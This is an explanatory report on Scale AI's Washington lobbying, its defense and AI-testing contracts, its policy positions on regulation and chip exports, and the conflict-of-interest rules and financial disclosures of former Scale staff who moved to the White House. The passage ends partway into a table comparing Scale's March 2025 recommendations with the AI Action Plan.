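# Scale AI's lobbying, policy positions and ties to US government officials

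## Scale AI's arrival in Washington, 2020 to 2022

Scale AI is an American company that prepares the data that artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from, tests the finished systems, and builds AI software for businesses and government agencies. It has lobbied in Washington since 2021, mostly on defense bills, and has argued for government testing of AI, light regulation and a hard line on China. Michael Kratsios, its managing director from 2021 to January 2025, now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates federal technology policy. Scale therefore sells to the government it lobbies, and a former executive helps set that government's AI policy. The public record only partly shows how much influence this has given the company.

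### What Scale sells and what it wants

Scale's original product is labeled data. Many AI systems learn from examples marked with the right answer, such as a photograph in which someone has outlined every truck. Scale pays independent contractors to do much of this work. The company calls them contributors, while the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) use the more common name, taskers. In April 2021, *Data-labeling company Scale AI valued at $7.3 billion with new funding* (Kahn, 2021) reported that Scale had just raised $325 million at that valuation. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile of Kratsios by an advocacy group, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, General Motors and the US military among Scale's clients.

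The company has since moved toward software and services. In July 2026, it hired Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as CEO. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) interpreted the choice as a sign that Scale no longer sees itself mainly as a data firm. Scale's government work already combines data work with software and services. For one Army contract, Scale lists image labeling, datasets for generative AI, model development, and testing and evaluation (measuring an AI system's abilities, reliability and risks before and during its use).

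This range of products explains much of what Scale wants from Washington. When Congress adds money for military AI, some of it pays for datasets and software of the kind Scale makes. A rule requiring agencies to test AI systems before using them would create customers for its testing business, while strict regulation of AI developers would burden the companies that buy its data. Scale's stake in China policy is less direct. Limits on Chinese developers help their American competitors, some of whom are Scale's customers, and rivalry with China is a standard argument for spending more on military AI. Scale may believe in the policies that profit it, but its advice to the government tends to match its commercial interest, which matters when weighing that advice.

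### The Army contract and the hiring of Michael Kratsios

Scale was a defense contractor before it registered to lobby. In September 2020 the Army awarded it a fixed-price contract worth $90.9 million to develop methods for producing annotated military datasets. Edwards (2020), citing the Defense Department's announcement, reported that the Army had received one bid and committed $16.5 million at the outset. The total had reached $105.6 million by the time the contract ended in September 2024, according to HigherGov, which compiles procurement records. The Army used a broad agency announcement, an open call under which bidders propose research of their own design. Rivals were therefore not necessarily offering to do the same job, which makes the single bid weaker evidence of a closed process.

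The customer was the Army Research Laboratory, and Kratsios was the Pentagon official who supervised the military's laboratories at the time. Before joining the government, he studied politics at Princeton, worked briefly as a banking analyst, and in 2010 joined Clarium Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund. He became its chief financial officer and then served as chief of staff at Thiel Capital until 2017. These dates come from the questionnaire he completed for the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025. Thiel, who co-founded the defense software company Palantir, was an early backer of Donald Trump (Braswell, 2025, *Michael Kratsios Nomination to Direct OSTP Sent to US Senate*).

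Kratsios joined the first Trump White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer of the United States. Two years later the Senate unanimously confirmed him as chief technology officer, and he led work on the American AI Initiative, the country's first national AI strategy. In July 2020 he also became acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Stanford HAI's *Michael J.K. Kratsios* ranks that post third in the Defense Department. He oversaw the research agency DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency, the Defense Innovation Unit and the department's laboratories, with a budget of more than $60 billion.

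The Army hired Scale while Kratsios, who later became Scale's managing director, oversaw defense research. He does not appear in the Defense Department's announcement or the procurement record. An Army contracting office handled the award, and an official at his level would not ordinarily pick the contractor for a project of this size. The overlap in dates is not evidence that he favored the company.

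Kratsios joined Scale in March 2021, about two months after leaving office. The company announced the appointment at the end of May, giving his titles as managing director and head of strategy in a statement carried by AIwire as *Former US CTO Michael Kratsios Joins Scale AI* (2021). He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the job meant bringing AI pilot projects to enterprises, according to Braswell. The résumé he gave the Senate Commerce Committee four years later describes a broader role, in which he led business strategy and global affairs and oversaw the enterprise and public sector businesses, international expansion, and "strategic engagements with governments and policymakers". When senators asked about the pay and treatment of Scale's contributors, he said he had not worked on the part of the business that dealt with them.

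Federal law allowed senior officials to join contractors but restricted what they could say to former colleagues. Section 207 of title 18 of the US Code permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the executive branch on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took part personally and substantially. For two years after they leave office, the bar also covers specific matters that were pending under their official responsibility during their last year. For one year, senior officials also may not contact their former agency to seek official action for someone else. If the Army contract fell under Kratsios's official responsibility, he could not have spoken for Scale about it to the Army until January 2023.

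The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018 also barred the Defense Department's most senior officers and their civilian equivalents from lobbying the executive branch about department matters for one or two years after they left, depending on rank. It is less clear how the ban applied to officials in acting posts. These rules left former executive-branch officials largely free to approach Congress, and section 207 generally allowed them to advise an employer behind the scenes. Trump's appointees had made a stricter pledge in 2017 not to lobby their own agencies for five years, but Trump released them from it as his first term ended.

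### How a lobbying report works

Scale registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) on April 26, 2021, about a month after Kratsios arrived. The act requires lobbying firms and companies with their own lobbyists to file a public report each quarter. Most of what outsiders can know about Scale's lobbying comes from these reports.

The U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as a person who is paid to make more than one contact with a covered official on behalf of a client, and who spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior political appointees, and generals and admirals. Lobbying includes both the contact and the research and planning behind it. A company that employs a lobbyist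 must register if its lobbying costs exceed a threshold. Before 2025, this threshold was $14,000 a quarter, according to the legal blog Inside Political Law (2025). For an outside firm, the threshold was $3,000 in income from the client. The figures are now $16,000 and $3,500.

On these forms, a company with its own lobbyists reports "expenses", an estimate that covers salaries, overhead and any fees to outside lobbying firms. An outside firm reports "income", the amount the client paid it for lobbying. If a company spends $100,000 on its own staff and $30,000 on a firm, it should report $130,000 and the firm should report $30,000, so adding the two figures counts the fee twice. Filers round to the nearest $10,000, so a firm with $5,700 in income reports $10,000. Sums below $5,000 appear only as "less than $5,000".

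Reports also name the lobbyists. The first time a lobbyist is listed for a client, the filer must disclose any covered position the lobbyist held in the previous 20 years, meaning a job in Congress or a senior job in the executive branch.

The filings still omit a good deal. Filers state which chambers and agencies they contacted but not which people, and they need not break spending down by bill. They can also leave out the name of an employee who lobbies for less than a fifth of the working week. The U.S. House guidance gives the example of a defense contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to discuss renewing a contract with a Pentagon official. The company includes the cost of the trip in its total but does not name the executive. Technical conversations that an existing contract requires do not count as lobbying contacts, but attempts to win a new contract do. The act also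 exempts testimony to congressional committees and replies to an agency's published request for comments. Scale later used these two channels, though both usually leave a public record.

In its lobbying report for July to September 2021, Scale AI (2021) gave its expenses as $120,000, which after rounding means roughly $115,000 to $125,000. Scale is listed as both registrant and client because it was lobbying on its own behalf. It used "Method A", the LDA's own definition of lobbying; the alternative, a tax-law definition, would also have counted state and grassroots campaigns. Under defense, the only issue code listed, Scale described an effort to teach Congress "the importance of data infrastructure" for better algorithms, and to advocate for AI programs in two bills. These were the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2022, the yearly law that sets US defense policy,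 and the Intelligence Authorization Act, which does a similar job for the intelligence agencies. Scale listed one lobbyist, Jason Schmid, whose covered position was professional staff member of the House Armed Services Committee. It reported contacting the House, the Senate and the Defense Department.

The House Armed Services Committee drafts the House version of the NDAA, so Scale had hired someone who knew from the inside how its main lobbying target was written. The form does not specify which AI programs Scale favored, or whether it sought money for them or a change in their terms. Under the official guidance, filers with an interest in a few parts of a long bill are meant to describe those parts, and "Artificial Intelligence programs" is a loose description by that standard. The sum was also modest, about a third of the $340,000 that the Revolving Door Project reports for Scale's lobbying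 in 2021.

Kratsios's name is not on the quarterly report. If Scale had listed him as a lobbyist, it would have had to disclose his White House and Pentagon posts as covered positions. In 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee asked him to describe any activity of the past ten years aimed at "directly or indirectly influencing" legislation or public policy, and he answered "None". That answer suggests he never registered as a lobbyist, but one quarterly report and his own statement as a nominee don't prove it for his nearly four years at the company.

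Taken literally, Kratsios's answer is hard to reconcile with his résumé, which includes engagements with policymakers, or with his October 2023 appearance before a House committee, where he introduced himself as Scale's managing director. He may have understood the question, which also asks for "the names of clients represented", to mean professional lobbying. Under the 20 percent test, an executive can supervise a company's dealings with government, and take part in some of them, without legally becoming a lobbyist. The Revolving Door Project says Scale's 2021 lobbying took place "under Kratsios's leadership", but Wang was chief executive, and the filings do not show who directed the lobbying.

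### A testing agreement and a Trump-connected firm, 2022

Scale's next prominent defense award concerned testing. In February 2021 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which promoted the use of AI across the military, asked companies to offer test and evaluation services. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that the center planned to sign several blanket purchase agreements under a ceiling of more than $249 million. These agreements set terms in advance so that agencies can order quickly, but they do not oblige agencies to order anything.

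A year later Scale AI (2022) announced its selection as a "government-wide AI partner" under a "$249 million-ceiling" agreement. The press release did not mention the other winners. JAIC signed agreements with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses, and each agreement had a ceiling of up to $15 million. As of April 2025, HigherGov's record of Scale's agreement showed no money committed. The award put Scale on a list of approved sellers and gave it something to publicize. The large sums came later through other contracts, including a $500 million Pentagon deal that Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported in May 2026.

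In the same year, Scale's lobbying spending more than tripled to $1.17 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. Of that, $120,000 went to Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with close ties to Trump. The project lists Susie Wiles, later Trump's White House chief of staff, Pam Bondi, later attorney general, and Trent Morse, later a deputy director of presidential personnel, among the firm's alumni, but does not connect any of them with the work for Scale. Besides military AI, Scale's lobbying that year covered "job creation with AI technology with public-private partnerships", a subject not closely related to the Pentagon programs in its 2021 report.

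Joe Biden was president in 2022 and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, so hiring a firm with Trump connections gave Scale no direct line to the people then running the government. The connections may have helped with Republican members, or Scale may have wanted friends in place for a change of administration, but the spending figures don't show which. The relationship seems to have been short. For 2023 the group names two other outside firms, Cornerstone Government Affairs and the Halcrow Group, both working on the AI provisions of the defense bill.

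## Positions on AI testing, regulation and chip exports, 2023 to April 2025

Scale's testimony and public letters show what it wanted from government more clearly than its lobbying reports do. Alexandr Wang, the founder and chief executive at the time, testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee on July 18, 2023. In September, Brennan, who ran the public sector business, spoke to a House Judiciary subcommittee about American leadership in AI (Brennan, 2023), and in October Kratsios testified on managing AI's risks. Wang took part in a Senate forum on AI and national security in December. When he appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025, a Republican member told him, "You're becoming a regular up here," according to The Japan Times.

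### The testing proposal

Scale signed the Biden White House's voluntary AI commitments on September 12, 2023, with seven other companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. OpenAI, Google and five other developers had signed in July. The main promises were to test products internally and externally before release, invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), these promises were to last until regulation covered much the same issues, and each company's responsibilities depended on its role in developing AI.

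Scale mostly supplied other developers, so signing the commitments probably demanded less of it than of a company about to release a large model. Signing was also good for business. Scale AI's *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) argued that the commitments could succeed only with robust testing of the underlying models, a service the company sold. A month earlier, more than two thousand people at the DEF CON hacker convention had used a Scale platform to probe eight leading language models for weaknesses, in an exercise supported by the White House.

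The October testimony of Kratsios (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, is the most detailed account of what Scale wanted from government. He proposed testing AI systems according to their use, with more rigorous tests for riskier uses. An AI tool that diagnoses disease would face strict testing by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already regulates medical devices, while a program that recommends movies would face much less. Some risks of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, aren't specific to one industry. Kratsios suggested that the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have supercomputers and scientists from many fields, test for those risks.

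Testing also requires standards, which Kratsios conceded were still "a technical work in progress". He pointed to industry groups that were drafting them. Scale's own method combined automated scoring with human judgment. Wang later described the general technique at a think tank event, recorded in CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The tester runs a model through a very large number of scenarios, each with a task specified in advance, and measures how well it does. The tasks can range in difficulty from a math question to a legal review that requires searching the internet and a client's files. Once the system is in use, its operator monitors it for failures that the scenarios did not cover.

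Kratsios gave the least detail on what should happen when a system fails testing. He quoted federal guidance that regulators should separate acceptable risks from those that could cause unacceptable harm, or harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits. That gives a regulator grounds to refuse a product, but he proposed no pass mark and did not say who could keep a failing system off the market. In practice, that would depend on who tested it, since the FDA can already refuse to approve a medical device but a national laboratory has no such power over a chatbot.

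The proposal was firmer for the military. In his statement to the December forum, Wang (2023) asked Congress to pass a law requiring the Defense Department to conduct risk-based testing of AI systems before deploying them. Presumably the department would not deploy a system that failed, though he did not say so. He argued that testing was already standard for nearly everything else the department bought. Neither he nor Kratsios asked Congress to make developers of general-purpose models pass a test before release. The compulsory part of Scale's proposal thus applied to government purchases and products that agencies already regulated, and largely exempted the AI developers who were Scale's customers.

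Wang asked for $100 million for AI testing, $200 million for putting AI into use in each of the military services, and $500 million for preparing government datasets for AI, including $300 million for the Defense Department. Scale's public arguments gave more attention to testing, but Wang requested five times as much money for data, the company's original business.

### Scale as the government's tester

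In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had absorbed the JAIC, gave Scale a one-year contract to devise a way of testing large language models. According to CDO Magazine, the work included benchmarks tailored to military uses, a platform to run them on, and real-time feedback for the people using the models. Scale was by then also selling the department a language-model product, Donovan, so it was helping to design tests for a class of products that included its own. Wang had told the Senate forum that Donovan, launched in May 2023, was the first large language model on a classified US government network.

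In February 2025, Scale received a second appointment, from the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that Scale was the first outside company authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release. The arrangement with Scale was meant to reach developers of any size.

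According to Scale AI's announcement, the institute and Scale's research lab, SEAL, would develop the tests together, in subjects that might include math, reasoning and coding. A developer could then volunteer a model, have Scale test it once, and choose whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad. The institute would use evaluation data to inform standards and policy. Scale gave no prices in the announcement and did not say whether the institute or the developer would pay. The arrangement set no consequence for a poor result, and a developer could keep one private. That limits its value as a safety check, since the developers with the most worrying results have the least reason to share them.

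Scale had a commercial interest in AI testing. Wang promoted SEAL, which Scale had recently launched, in the same statement in which he asked for testing funding, and Scale marketed a product called Scale Evaluation to public agencies. Scale could also end up testing its own customers' models, which would give it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. In April 2025 Wang named Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the buyers of its training data. A company that helps write a test and also sells training data for the tested skills can raise a model's scores without making it more reliable, even unintentionally.

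The usual argument for outside testing is that developers should not grade themselves. Scale made a version of this argument in its announcement, proposing that government create the benchmarks and independent companies run the tests. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing operations and would still fall short of demand. Scale had relevant expertise. SEAL had worked on a benchmark for hazardous knowledge about biological and cyber weapons, and had created Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of reasoning, with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The institute also helped design the tests, which was a further safeguard.

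This argument supports outside testers in general, but it does not settle whether a supplier to the developers should be one of them. At the April 2025 hearing, former deputy energy secretary David Turk argued for using government experts, according to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives. He said AI companies lack the nuclear expertise to judge whether a model could help a terrorist build a weapon, while scientists at the national laboratories have it. Scale compared its tests to college readiness exams, but it would be helping to write those tests while also selling developers help with training their models.

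It is hard to tell how much testing the agreement produced. When the CSIS interviewer asked Wang on May 1, 2025 how the partnership was going, he explained why testing matters but gave no count of models or results. A month later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and MeriTalk quoted him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The change was smaller for developers than the rhetoric suggested. CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and became industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). By May 2026 it was signing new agreements with developers for government evaluations before and after a model's release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), so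 the government had not left testing to outside companies.

### Regulation and state laws

Scale wanted the government to regulate what people do with AI, through existing agencies where possible. In written testimony in April 2025, Wang (2025) compared AI to a laptop, which can be used for research or for hacking, and the government punishes the hacking rather than regulating the laptop. This comparison is in tension with Scale's support for testing frontier models, which is closer to inspecting the laptop. The two positions are compatible if tests of general-purpose models are used to inform developers and officials, not to decide whether a model may be released, as was the case under the agreement with the AI Safety Institute.

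Wang said agencies should carry out a "regulatory gap analysis" before writing new rules, to work out which existing rules already cover AI and fill any gaps. Kratsios had urged similar caution in 2023, when he told Congress to make sure that agencies carried out existing law first. He cited a Stanford study that found agencies had implemented less than 40 percent of 45 legal requirements on AI. Some of these requirements came from executive orders issued in 2019 and 2020, when he worked on technology policy in the Trump White House. Neither man proposed or explicitly opposed a new AI regulator.

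Wang asked for "one single federal AI governance standard". He pointed to more than 700 AI bills introduced in the states in 2024, with different definitions and ways of proving compliance. His request leans toward preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, but he did not use the word or say what should happen to state laws already in force.

Scale's view of California's SB 1047 is unclear. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to adopt safety plans and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wang did not mention the bill in his April testimony or in his January 2025 letter to Trump. Scale may have disliked the bill because it regulated models rather than their uses and would have burdened Scale's customers, but mandatory audits could also have brought work to Scale,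 which tests models.

Wang also asked Congress and the administration to keep "all relevant policies" flexible enough for people to do the new work of training and evaluating AI. He did not name the policies, but labor rules on independent contractors would be an obvious candidate, because Scale's marketplace relied on hundreds of thousands of people and paid out nearly $500 million worldwide in 2024.

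### The letter to Trump

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Scale ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" and directed readers to a five-point plan. Wang had attended the inauguration. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, quoted him as saying that he had spent the weekend talking with people entering the administration, including some cabinet secretaries, and that "they're listening". Little of this would appear in a lobbying report, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts material published for the public and generally doesn't cover contacts with people who have not yet taken office.

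In the full letter, Scale AI asked the president to shift federal AI spending toward computing power and data, review regulations that affect AI work, make every agency's data usable by AI by 2027, and expand energy production. It also proposed sector-by-sector rules combined with tests of frontier models, for which NIST would develop the standards. Wang claimed that the government spent roughly 90 percent of its AI money on algorithms, while leading technology companies put about 60 percent into computing power, 30 percent into data and 10 percent into algorithms. He wanted federal spending to look more like theirs, but they are not obviously the right model, because companies have less reason to pay for basic research, one of the main things a government can add. A 30 percent share for data would also have greatly enlarged the market for Scale's main product.

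Wang also wrote that China's government spent about ten times as much as the US government on putting AI to use. In December 2023 he had told the Senate forum that Chinese government spending on AI that year was $14.75 billion, against a US budget request of $5.5 billion, a ratio of less than three to one. The two comparisons may measure different things, but Wang did not explain in the letter how he arrived at the tenfold figure.

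Scale's tone had changed with the administration. In 2023 it praised Biden's leadership, cited his AI Bill of Rights and wrote that safety had to advance together with capabilities. In January 2025 Wang told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." He added that the country still needed standards to prevent major harms. Scale's requests changed less. Under both presidents it asked for money for data, standards for testing and rules by sector.

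### DeepSeek's chips and export controls

That same month the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that rivaled the best American ones. US export controls had barred the sale of Nvidia's H100, then a leading chip for training AI, to China since October 2022. Wang told CNBC that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the controls. He offered no evidence or source in the remarks Zafar quotes in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*.

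DeepSeek's own research paper gave a different account of its hardware, reporting that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks if all the chips ran continuously. Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher who also conducted the interview with Wang, testified to Congress that the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023 and that Chinese buyers acquired an enormous number of the permitted chips before then. Nvidia backed DeepSeek's account, though it had its own reasons to do so. The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* quoted Nvidia as calling the computing power involved "fully export control compliant".

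These accounts do not directly contradict Wang, because a company can own far more chips than it uses to train one model. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20, but that only about 10,000 of them were H100s. Wang may therefore have been close on the total but wrong about the type of chip. If so, much of the stock could have been legal. Reuters later spoke to three industry insiders who thought DeepSeek did have some H100s but probably far fewer than 50,000, as Notebookcheck relayed in June 2025. In the same report, a US official alleged that DeepSeek had tried to buy H100s through shell companies in Southeast Asia, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s.

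Evidence that emerged in 2026 did not settle the dispute. The House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted Nvidia records that match DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million H800 hours, but the records may simply repeat it. In February a US official said DeepSeek had trained a newer model on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). If true, this supports Wang's broader suspicion that DeepSeek was getting around the controls, but not his count of H100s.

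Wang accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of holding banned chips, but he asked for few new restrictions. He told CNBC that the existing controls would limit DeepSeek in the future. He did not mention chip controls in his letter to Trump, and in a March submission to the White House, Scale AI recommended reviewing and better enforcing the existing controls before adding any. In April he testified that the controls had helped preserve the American lead in computing power "for the time being", but that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers were catching up. He was firmer about keeping China out of the international network of AI safety institutes, through which he wanted the United States to spread its testing standards.

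When asked about chip controls at CSIS, Wang called the subject complicated and recommended neither tightening nor loosening them. He argued that DeepSeek had matched American models with much less computing power, so algorithms and data would also help decide the race. In January he had put more weight on computing power, telling Albergotti that a country's AI capabilities would be "directly related" to how much of it the country had. In April he told Congress that whichever country won on data would almost certainly win overall.

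## Former Scale staff at the White House and the AI Action Plan, 2025 to 2026

In December 2024, President-elect Trump announced on Truth Social that Kratsios would direct OSTP and serve as an assistant to the president. Braswell reported that Trump sent the nomination to the Senate the following month. Kratsios left Scale on January 17, 2025, three days before the inauguration, and the Senate confirmed him on March 25 by 74 votes to 25.

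Much of the technology industry supported Kratsios's nomination. The hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), contains letters from trade associations, universities and conservative groups. It also contains a letter signed by founders, investors and executives, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. None of the listed signatories is from Scale.

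The director of OSTP has influence mainly through advice and coordination, such as by working with the White House budget office on research priorities. Kratsios told senators who asked about layoffs that OSTP "does not have hiring power over government agencies". OSTP does not award Pentagon contracts either, but it does write policy, and Trump had already ordered the director to help produce an AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy. According to the Revolving Door Project, Kratsios also chairs the president's council of science advisers with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. A former colleague at OSTP would therefore be more useful to a company seeking favorable policy than to one seeking a particular contract.

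### The conflict-of-interest rules

Two federal rules limit what an official can do for a former employer. The ethics agreement of Ethan Klein, another former Scale worker chosen for OSTP, sets out both (U.S. Office of Government Ethics [OGE], 2025). The first, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, is a criminal law. It forbids officials to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. They can comply by selling the asset (divestiture), staying out of the matter (recusal), or getting a written waiver.

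The second, an impartiality regulation (5 CFR 2635.502), applies even when the official has no money at stake. For a year after leaving an employer, an official must stay out of any particular matter involving specific parties if the former employer is a party or represents one. Ethics officials can authorize exceptions.

A contract, lawsuit or investigation involves specific parties. A regulation covering every company that sells AI training data involves no specific parties, but it still counts as a particular matter because it is aimed at an identifiable group. A national strategy that affects most of the economy is usually too broad to be a particular matter, although a narrow measure within it might be one.

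Suppose an official left Scale six months ago and still owns its stock. Both rules would bar him from taking part in a decision on renewing a Scale contract. Only section 208 would bar him from writing a regulation for AI data suppliers, and only until he sold the stock. Neither would normally stop him from working on a national AI strategy.

In March 2025 the White House gave Sacks, who had kept his investments, a waiver from the financial rule. The waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", which let him work on regulations that affected his holdings, according to Jacobin's *Trump’s Crypto-Invested AI Czar Cleared to Oversee Crypto* (2025).

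Trump's 2017 ethics pledge and Biden's 2021 pledge required appointees to stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for two years. Trump revoked Biden's pledge on his first day back in office. That left the one-year rule, under which Kratsios's recusal from Scale's affairs could end in January 2026.

### Kratsios's Scale stock

As a nominee, Kratsios reported $751,000 in salary and bonus from Scale, according to ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, which reproduces his disclosure. He also reported vested stock options and shares, each worth $1 million to $5 million, for a total stake of $2 million to $10 million. The shares had brought him $1 million to $5 million in capital gains, which suggests that he had already sold some. When he left, he forfeited his unvested options but kept the vested ones, with seven years to exercise them.

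Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee that, if confirmed, he would divest his Scale equity and options, his bitcoin and his ether. His ethics agreement, the letter in which a nominee sets out how he will resolve conflicts of interest, required him to do so. His next annual report, *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kratsios, 2026), lists no Scale stock or options and no cryptocurrency. It lists a final $21,953 in pay from Scale, a retirement account invested in an index fund, and a health savings account held in cash. Scale no longer contributes to either account, and their value does not depend on Scale's performance.

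He seems to have kept his promise to divest, but it is not clear when he sold or for how much. A U.S. Office of Government Ethics (OGE) index lists two certificates of divestiture for him, numbered 2025-062 and 2025-063. A certificate lets an official who sells an asset to avoid a conflict of interest postpone the capital gains tax if he reinvests the proceeds in Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. The index does not name the assets or give dates. Officials who took office in the spring of 2025 hold certificates with nearby numbers, so OGE probably issued his around then, and he would have sold afterward.

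The timing matters because Meta invested in Scale that June. The deal doubled Scale's valuation from $13.8 billion the year before and provided money to reward shareholders, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Kratsios probably missed that gain if he sold in April. If he still held the stock in mid-June, his shares could have roughly doubled in value, and his options would have risen by a larger percentage because their purchase price was fixed.

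Klein's agreement gave him 90 days from confirmation to certify that he had complied with it. On the same schedule, Kratsios's deadline would have been June 23, about ten days after Meta completed its deal, so he could have sold before or after the deal and still met the deadline.

One purchase suggests a later sale. On August 18, 2025, Kratsios bought $1 million to $5 million of an S&P 500 index fund. If he was reinvesting proceeds under a certificate, the 60-day limit would put the sale on or after June 19, after Meta's deal was done. But he may have used other money, since he had reported $1 million to $5 million in one bank account as a nominee. His 2026 report listed $5 million to $25 million in that account. Selling the Scale stock could explain the increase, but he did not report where the money came from, and the ranges are too wide to calculate a sale price.

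The sale also does not appear in ProPublica's list of his trades, which includes many fund purchases of under $15,000, or in his 2026 report, which has "None" under transactions. This does not show that he broke a rule, because the form allows some exceptions and a separate filing may cover the sale. The public learned more about Sacks's investments, because the White House posted a memo in June 2025 on his divestment from AI companies including xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025).

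Kratsios's forms also give conflicting dates for his departure from Scale. Both disclosures give January 17, 2021, which is before he joined the company, and his answers to the Senate give January 17, 2024. These are almost certainly slips, because his résumé and the lists of positions in the disclosures show that he left in 2025. The date matters because the recusal period runs from his departure, and if he had left in January 2024, it would have expired before he took office.

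### Ethan Klein and other former Scale workers

Trump chose Klein to be US chief technology officer and associate director of OSTP, the post Kratsios held in the first Trump administration. Klein was an intern at Scale from April 2021 to January 2025, according to ProPublica's *Ethan A. Klein*. For much of that time he was also a graduate researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent the summer of 2024 at the investment bank Lazard and volunteered for Trump's transition team starting in September.

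Klein's financial tie to Scale looks much weaker than Kratsios's. He reported no Scale stock or options and did not list the company as having paid him more than $5,000 in a year, though the form may not cover the start of his internship. The two men joined and left at nearly the same times, but the disclosure does not show whether Klein worked for Kratsios.

In his ethics agreement, dated May 20, 2025, Klein promised to stay out of specific matters involving Scale for one year after his resignation from the company in January, which left about eight months when he signed. He also promised to stay out of specific matters involving Maxar Technologies, the satellite company that employs his spouse, for as long as that job lasts. Neither promise bars him from working on general AI policy.

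Other former Scale workers may have joined the government without attracting notice. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) counted 128 confidential financial disclosure reports at OSTP and seven public ones. Outsiders can therefore use these forms to check the past employers of the office's leaders, but not of most of its staff.

### The Labor Department inquiry

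Scale was also under federal investigation when Kratsios returned to government. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that the Labor Department was examining whether Scale had complied with the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and overtime. The inquiry had begun under Biden, and the department had dropped it by May.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already raised the subject in written questions to Kratsios during his nomination. She cited a *Washington Post* report that Scale had delayed or canceled payments to workers in the Philippines and often paid them less than the minimum wage. She also cited lawsuits alleging that Scale misclassified American workers as contractors and showed some of them disturbing images without adequate safeguards. Former workers had also complained to her office about wage theft.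 Kratsios said he had not worked on that side of the business, but he had disclosed that he was a defendant in a proposed class action, filed in December 2024, in which contractors accused a former employer of his of breaking California labor law. He did not name the employer, but it was almost certainly Scale.

No public evidence links the end of the inquiry to Kratsios or Klein. OSTP has no authority over the Labor Department's investigators. The impartiality rule also barred Kratsios from taking part without authorization, because an investigation of Scale involves a specific party. Officials could have ignored that rule, or closed the case to please a well-connected company without being asked, and outsiders would probably not find out. But a more ordinary explanation is that on May 1, 2025, the department told its investigators to stop applying Biden's 2024 rule on who counts as an independent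 contractor, which would have weakened any case that depended on it. The change helped many companies that rely on contractors.

### Scale's proposals and the AI Action Plan

The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, under an order Trump had signed in January, according to Akin (2025). Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, signed its introduction. Dean Ball, a former think tank researcher then advising OSTP, was the main staff drafter.

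Scale AI had sent OSTP its recommendations in March, in response to a public request for comments, and had grouped them under the headings Protect, Promote, Unleash and Innovate. Two days after the plan came out, Scale AI's *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed it and said that many of its pillars "closely reflect" the company's recommendations, which they do on most points.

| Scale's request, March 2025 | The AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
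|---|---|
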